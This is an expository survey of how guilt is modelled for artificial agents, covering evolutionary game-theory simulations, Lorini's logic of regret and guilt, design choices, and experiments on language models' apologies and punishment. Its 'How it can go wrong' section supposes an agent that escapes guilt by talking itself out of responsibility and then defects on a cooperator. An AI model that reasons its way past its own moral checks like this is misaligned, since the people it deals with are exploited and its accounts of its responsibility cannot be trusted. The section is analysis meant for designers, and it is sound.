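The game matters as well. Torsell's model has the same two layers as Lorini and Mühlenbernd's, with learning by fictitious play during a lifetime of 50 rounds and selection on material payoff between generations, but its agents bargain. Two agents each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of 10, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. Selfish agents care only about their own share, and fair-minded ones also dislike inequality. These are the average lifetime earnings when that dislike is mild:

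| | Against a selfish agent | Against a fair-minded agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent** | 228 | 223 |
| **Fair-minded agent** | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded agents do better than selfish ones against either type, so they take over from any starting share above zero. In Torsell's simulations with 200 agents, they took over in 990 of 1,000 runs. They are less willing to settle for a low demand, and two of them agree on an equal split sooner, after about 2.8 rounds on average compared with 6.1 for two selfish agents.

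The guilt-prone type has no such advantage when it is rare, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for selfish players of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A sensitive agent needs another sensitive agent to sustain it. In bargaining, by contrast, an equal split is already an equilibrium for selfish players, so fairness only has to help them find it.

### Guilt as self-punishment

A second line of research starts from what people do after they wrong someone. The biologist Robert Trivers speculated that guilt evolved because it makes defection less attractive. To test this, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent a counter of its wrongdoings and a threshold. An agent whose count reaches the threshold has to relieve its guilt by apologising or punishing itself, which subtracts γ (gamma) from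 its actual payoff. The apology does nothing for the victim except show that the agent feels guilty.

In the basic version, agents either never feel guilty or feel guilty after every defection. Some always cooperate, some always defect without guilt, and others keep defecting even though guilt lowers their payoff. Cooperation depends on agents who defect in the first round, lose γ to guilt, and then start cooperating. An experiment by Ketelaar and Au, cited by Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, gives this type some plausibility. It found that inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma more cooperative.

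Pereira and colleagues used the same game as above with 1 subtracted from every payoff, and had each pair play ten rounds. In their first model, agents feel guilty about defecting whatever the partner does. A reformed agent then keeps cooperating with a guiltless defector, who earns 18 over the ten rounds while the reformed agent loses 9 plus γ. Guiltless defectors dominated the population at every value of γ.

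In the second model, agents feel guilty only if the partner cooperated or also showed guilt, so they no longer reform for the benefit of guiltless defectors. When two of these guilt-prone agents meet, each earns 9 − γ over the ten rounds, whereas guiltless defectors earn 0 from each other, so γ has to be below 9. It also has to be above 1, or agents who show guilt but keep defecting would do better than those who reform. If γ is 0.5, such an agent can take 18 points from a reformed partner and lose only 5 to guilt.

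The limits of 1 and 9 come from comparing strategies two at a time. When all five strategies competed, the reforming type was the most common only for γ between about 1 and 1.5. This range widened to about 1 to 5 when cooperation gave the partner four times what the cooperator gave up, instead of twice. Agents who tolerated several of their own defections before feeling guilty could also spread, but under tighter limits on γ, and they took longer to start cooperating.

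Pereira and colleagues criticise Gaudou and colleagues for putting guilt into a utility function and ignoring its social role. In a companion paper, *Evolutionary Game Theory Modelling of Guilt*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) add that their own agents spread by imitation and keep no individual histories. They also contrast their work with an earlier evolutionary model based on behaviour such as apology, in which guilt-prone agents never defect first and feeling guilty does not reduce fitness.

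The criticism is fair in one respect, since Lorini's agents ignore what their partners feel. But Rawlsian guilt depends on what the partner does, since defecting on a defector causes none, much as in Pereira and colleagues' second model. With the payoffs that Gaudou and colleagues used, utilitarian guilt does not depend on what the partner does, as in Pereira and colleagues' first model. Despite their different methods, the two groups therefore agree that agents who feel guilty about defecting even on defectors get exploited, and that guilt that depends on the partner can be advantageous.

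The two models differ on whether feeling guilty makes an agent less successful. Lorini and Mühlenbernd's agents only anticipate guilt, which doesn't count towards their fitness, while guilt directly lowers the fitness of Pereira and colleagues' agents. Suppose guilt also lowers fitness by κ in the simple ten-round meta-game. A guilt-prone agent who cooperates with a defector in the first round then loses κ as well as the missing point, and the share that guilt-prone agents need in order to spread rises from 1/9 to (1 + κ)/(9 + κ), which is 20% for κ = 1 and 58% for κ = 10. If guilt drains energy or leads to penance that lowers fitness, evolution should favour much more moderate guilt than Lorini and Mühlenbernd's model suggests.

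### Who meets whom

In all these models of guilt, anyone can meet anyone. Cimpeanu and colleagues compared this kind of well-mixed population with two others: a lattice, where agents interact only with their neighbours on a grid, and a scale-free network, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. Strategies again spread by imitation. When an agent compares itself with a more successful one, the probability that it copies the other's strategy depends on the gap between them. With the settings used for the main results, an advantage of 1 point gives a 73% chance of imitation.

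They also let two kinds of guilt compete. Social guilt arises only if the partner feels guilty too, and it carries an extra cost because agents must make an effort to observe what others feel. Non-social guilt avoids this cost but leaves the agent open to exploitation. On both kinds of network, guilt-prone strategies dominated over a wider range of costs than in the well-mixed population, and cooperation was significantly higher. Even non-social guilt could survive, because guilt-prone agents formed clusters where they mostly met each other and guiltless defectors could reach few of them.

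This qualifies the earlier finding that guilt has to depend on the partner's guilt. An agent in a well-mixed population without memory of individuals has no other protection, but on a network its neighbours can protect it. Gaudou and colleagues' agents are protected in a third way, by keeping a separate record of each partner, which lets them meet everyone and still cooperate only with those who reciprocate. This works only if they can recognise their partners and meet them often enough to learn.

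## Specifying guilt for an artificial agent

Lorini and his colleagues gave their simulated agents the payoff table and the norm in advance, but a robot on a hospital ward has neither. In the talk where he presented the guilt formula, Lorini named drones, autonomous vehicles and social robots as applications. He wanted such machines to recognise a society's norms and the sanctions behind them, internalise those norms, work out who is or may become responsible for what, and feel moral emotions as a result. A payoff table shows who is responsible only if somebody has already listed every option and its consequences. Lorini also defined these emotions in logic, so a program can use what it knows about a situation to derive whether it has reason to feel guilty.

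### Who could have prevented it

The logic is called STIT, short for "seeing to it that". An agent sees to it that something is the case if its choice guarantees that result whatever everyone else does. A group can do the same through its members' joint choice. Philosophers developed STIT in the 1990s, and *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2009) used it to define regret.

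Their example is a plant in the care of two agents, each of whom can water it or do nothing. It survives only if exactly one of them waters it. Suppose both do, and it dies. Neither has seen to it that the plant dies, because it would have lived if the other had held back. If agents were responsible only for what they had guaranteed, both would be excused. Lorini and Schwarzentruber therefore use a weaker condition. A person or group J could have prevented χ (chi, any statement about the world) if χ is true and the choices of everyone outside J did not guarantee it:

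CHP_J χ = χ ∧ ¬[everyone except J] χ

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the brackets stand for "sees to it that". By this test, each of the two could have prevented the plant's death.

The condition has to cover groups because sometimes no individual could have made a difference. The example would show this if a single watering were enough to kill the plant. If both water it, neither could have saved it alone, but together they could have.

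An agent regrets χ if it desires that χ be false and knows that it could have prevented χ:

REGRET_i χ = DES_i ¬χ ∧ K_i CHP_i χ

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who loses with rock against paper regrets losing, since scissors would have won. A player rejoices after winning if they know that another choice would have lost. The journal version, *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual emotions* (2011), also covers disappointment.

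A machine needs definitions it can check. In the full version of STIT with groups, no program can decide for every formula whether some situation would make it true. Lorini and Schwarzentruber avoided this problem by leaving out nested statements such as "Ann sees to it that Bob sees to it that the door is shut". They proved that a program can always decide whether a remaining formula can be true, even with several agents who reason about each other's knowledge, though it may take a long time.

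### From regret to guilt

Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, extended the approach to emotions that depend on who is responsible. For guilt, a moral value takes the place of the desire. A simple way to write this, adapted from the regret formula and not taken from their article, is:

GUILT_i χ = VAL_i ¬χ ∧ K_i CHP_i χ

In words, my values require that χ be false, and I know that I could have prevented it. The related emotions differ in who was responsible and whether the value was met:

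| | A moral value is violated | A moral value is fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| **I am responsible** | Guilt | Pride |
| **Someone else is responsible** | Disapproval | Approval |

These emotions can occur together. If both carers value the plant's life and both water it, each has reason to feel guilty and to disapprove of the other.

The article also covers collective guilt, which concerns what a group could have prevented. Its logic includes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The logic can therefore distinguish a group that openly recognises its responsibility from one whose members each realise it privately.

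Lorini, Longin and Mayor also distinguish what agents know before they choose, after choosing but before they learn what the others chose, and after all choices are public. Suppose a delivery robot turns left and blocks a stretcher coming round the corner. Afterwards it knows that turning right would have kept the way clear. If this knowledge is enough for guilt, the robot counts as guilty even though it was only unlucky. A designer who finds this too harsh can make guilt also require that the robot knew about the stretcher when it chose.

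The middle stage matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector doesn't yet know whether the other player cooperated. In Miettinen and Suetens's experiment, students who had broken an agreement reported guilt at this stage. If guilt requires knowing that one could have prevented a bad outcome, they may have had no reason to feel it yet. A realistic definition would therefore need degrees of belief, as would an agent that has to anticipate guilt before it acts. The definition is simpler if the value concerns only the agent's own conduct, such as keeping a promise, because an agent knows it has broken its word as soon as it has chosen.

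### The four outcomes again

The logical definition deals in values that an outcome either meets or violates, so the Rawlsian norm has to be split up before the two approaches can be compared. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two values are enough: nobody should get less than 1, and nobody should get less than 2. The following table applies the adapted definition, once both choices are public:

| You, other | Nobody below 1 | Nobody below 2 | Guilt in the numerical formula |
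|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Met | Met | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | Violated, and you could have prevented it | Violated, and you could have prevented it | 2κ |
| Cooperate, defect | Violated, and you could have prevented it | Violated, but not preventable by you alone | κ |
| Defect, defect | Met | Violated, but not preventable by you alone | 0 |

The two approaches agree exactly. Each violation that the player could have prevented adds one κ, so the numerical formula in effect counts them.

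Splitting up the norm also shows that the exploited cooperator's odd guilt depends entirely on the lower standard, which she could have met by defecting. An agent whose only value is that nobody should get less than 2 would feel guilty only as a lone defector, which fits the students' reports better. After mutual defection, neither player would feel individual guilt, but the pair would have grounds for collective guilt, because together they could have given each other 2.

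If only the lower standard applied, two defectors would instead have reason to be proud, because neither got less than 1 and either could have changed that by cooperating.

Unlike the numerical formula, the logic can represent a conflict between two values. In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini (2021) describes a doctor who values saving each of two patients but has only one ventilator. Whichever patient she saves, she could have saved the other, so the logical definition makes her guilty. The designer of a hospital robot has to choose whether the robot should treat an unavoidable death as its own wrongdoing.

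### What the designer has to choose

Some of the designer's choices concern desires. Lorini's survey in the *Journal of Applied Logics* (2017) gives the example of a robot that looks after an old person and acquires the desire to give them a medicine every day at 4 pm. The designer must specify moral values in the same way, and small differences in wording can matter. In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Mary thinks that children should return to school with masks and social distancing during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it doesn't follow that she wants them back without these measures.

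In that logic, one outcome is at least as good as another if it meets every value that the other meets. If a programmer enters "schools reopen" and "children wear masks" as two separate values, the agent will rank reopening without masks above staying closed without masks, a preference Mary never stated. If the programmer enters them as a single combined value, the agent ranks these two outcomes equally.

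This comparison requires no weights, but it leaves some outcomes unranked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose an agent's two values are that everyone gets at least 1 and that the total payoff is at least 3. Mutual defection meets only the first value, and one-sided defection meets only the second. Neither outcome ranks above the other, so the agent needs another criterion to choose between them.

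A designer can use numbers to settle such conflicts between desires and values. Lorini's *A logic for reasoning about moral agents* (2016) gives each agent a moral sensitivity m, which runs from zero (purely hedonistic) to a maximum (purely moral). In Lorini's slides, values have weight m and desires have the maximum minus m. For example, suppose sensitivity, desires and values are all measured from 0 to 10. If m is 2, a difference of 3 in the strength of two desires always decides the choice, because 8 × 3 is more than 2 × 10, the most that values can contribute. If m is 8, a difference of 3 between values outweighs any difference between desires.

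If material payoff stands for desire and ideality for moral value, this parameter is related to κ by κ = m / (maximum − m). On the scale of 10, m = 5 corresponds to κ = 1 and m = 9 to κ = 9. No finite κ corresponds to m = 10, because a purely moral agent doesn't care about its payoff at all. A small adjustment to m near the top of the scale therefore changes κ much more than the same adjustment near the bottom.

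The designer must also decide whether the agent's values may change. *A Logic of Evaluation* includes an operation called value expansion, which changes preferences indirectly by changing the values behind them. If expansion only adds a value, it can break a tie or make two ranked outcomes incomparable, but it can't reverse a preference. To reverse one, someone would have to remove a value or introduce weights. This limit partly protects the original values, but it also means that adding a correct value doesn't undo a mistaken one.

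### Planning without the emotion

Lorini's more recent work concerns agents that plan sequences of actions. The publication list *Emiliano Lorini* includes "Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values" and "Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning", both from 2023, and "Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf" from 2025. LTL is linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe what happens over a sequence of events, and LTLf is the version for finite sequences. A value in such a logic could require that the patient eventually gets the medicine and never gets it twice. A norm about final payoffs can't express the order of events.

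These titles still mention values and responsibility, but not guilt. The last title on the list to mention emotions is that of a 2020 chapter on cognitive agents and trust. An agent may not need guilt for planning, since giving weight to ideality leads to the same choices in the game models. Guilt could still matter after the agent has acted, if it prompts the agent to apologise or repair the damage.

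### How it can go wrong

Even with a good norm, an agent can misjudge its own responsibility. In the 2009 logic, whatever an agent knows is true, so an agent can't regret something it wrongly thinks it could have prevented. Lorini's survey defines guilt in terms of belief, which allows for mistakes. A vehicle that doesn't detect that its brakes have failed may wrongly conclude it could have stopped. If its list of options leaves out swerving, it may wrongly conclude that it wasn't responsible.

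STIT also assumes that no agent's choice can take away another agent's options. This assumption fails when two robots head for the same charging point and their options are "charge" and "wait", since only one can charge. The modeller has to describe the first option as "try to charge" instead. Otherwise, the model may include an alternative for one robot that the other had already made impossible.

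A more worrying failure comes from how people deal with guilt. Lorini's survey distinguishes two ways of coping with an emotion. After harming someone, a person can decide to repair the damage or reconsider her belief that she was responsible. Both relieve the guilt, but only repair helps the victim.

Lorini describes this in people. Extending it to machines is an inference, but the guilt formula shows how it could happen. Suppose an agent with κ = 1 plays against a cooperator under the Rawlsian norm. Cooperating is worth 2, and defecting is worth 3 − 2 = 1 after subtracting guilt, so the agent cooperates. Now suppose it expects a 60% chance of later persuading itself that it wasn't responsible. Its expected guilt falls from 2 to 0.8, which raises the value of defecting to 2.2, so it defects. In general, a chance q of finding an excuse reduces the agent's effective sensitivity from κ to κ(1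 − q).

Raising κ may not solve the problem. The survey describes a logical theory in which an agent starts coping once a negative emotion exceeds its tolerance. If guilt works the same way, an agent with a higher κ reaches that point sooner and has more to gain from an excuse. It would be safer to let a separate component that gains nothing from a lower guilt score judge responsibility. A high κ also creates a risk, seen in the simulations, that a schemer will exploit the agent.

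### What language models do when they say sorry

Many current agents run on language models, which produce emotional language without a programmed guilt term. When such a model writes that it feels remorse, the report is text, not the quantity that Lorini's formula subtracts from the payoff. Researchers can still test whether such reports accompany the behaviour that guilt is supposed to produce.

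In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told four models how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended and asked whether they wanted to apologise. Each model played against a copy of itself, and both players saw each other's messages before choosing again. The experiments produced 8,640 game records.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Neither of the norms that Gaudou and colleagues used explains this. Both models apologised after mutual defection, which gives no reason for guilt under the Rawlsian norm. They also apologised after one-sided defection in a version of the game where it left the total penalty unchanged, so a utilitarian would feel no guilt about it. A rule such as "apologise if you defected" fits better. Mistral Large 3 apologised even after being exploited, much like the exploited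 cooperator in Lorini's table. In all 30 such games where it had no information about earlier rounds, both players then defected.

Apologies didn't reliably predict cooperation either. After exploiting a cooperator, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in about 73% of the cases where it apologised and 41% of those where it didn't. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated in 49% of cases with an apology and 94% without one.

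In a second experiment, models that apologised could also take over some of the other player's penalty. These are the results after one-sided defection, with 30 games per model:

| Model | Games in which the defector paid compensation | Of these, followed by mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 |

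Three of the models apologised after mutual defection but paid nothing. Their compensation therefore matched the pattern of guilt in the human experiment more closely than their apologies did, because the lone defectors were the ones who felt guilty there. But the models decided when to apologise and pay, so the results don't show that apology or compensation caused the later cooperation. Ufeoshi and colleagues say they did not measure remorse.

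*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to Lorini's disapproval. It compared 4,068 agents based on four older language models with 1,159 adults. Each participant watched someone divide 30 points with another person, and could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The language models punished more often than people did, even when the split was 16 to 14, and the number of points they had to give up generally affected their decisions less.

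Having to rate their feelings before deciding made some participants more likely to punish. Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. A more modest reading is that a model that has just described a split as upsetting then acts consistently with what it wrote. In Lorini's formula, by contrast, an agent's guilt doesn't depend on whether anyone asks about it.

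In a third study, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues assigned the moral outlooks themselves. They simulated a band of hunter-gatherers with eight language-model agents. Two were selfish, two cared only for their kin, two cared for those who cared for others in return, and two cared for everyone. Children inherited their parents' type. Over 20 runs in four settings, the universal type survived to the end in 12 runs, the reciprocal type in 10, the kin-focused type in 8 and the selfish type in 4.

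When agents couldn't see each other's types, the universal type survived in all four runs and the reciprocal type in two. Zhou and colleagues explain that reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and shut them out, while nobody could misread agents who helped everyone. In the guilt simulations, by contrast, agents who cooperated with everyone were exploited, and those who responded to their partner's behaviour did better. Four runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest a problem that Lorini's agents never face, because they see exactly what a partner did. A robot that has to infer a stranger's intentions may refuse to cooperate with someone who would have cooperated in return.
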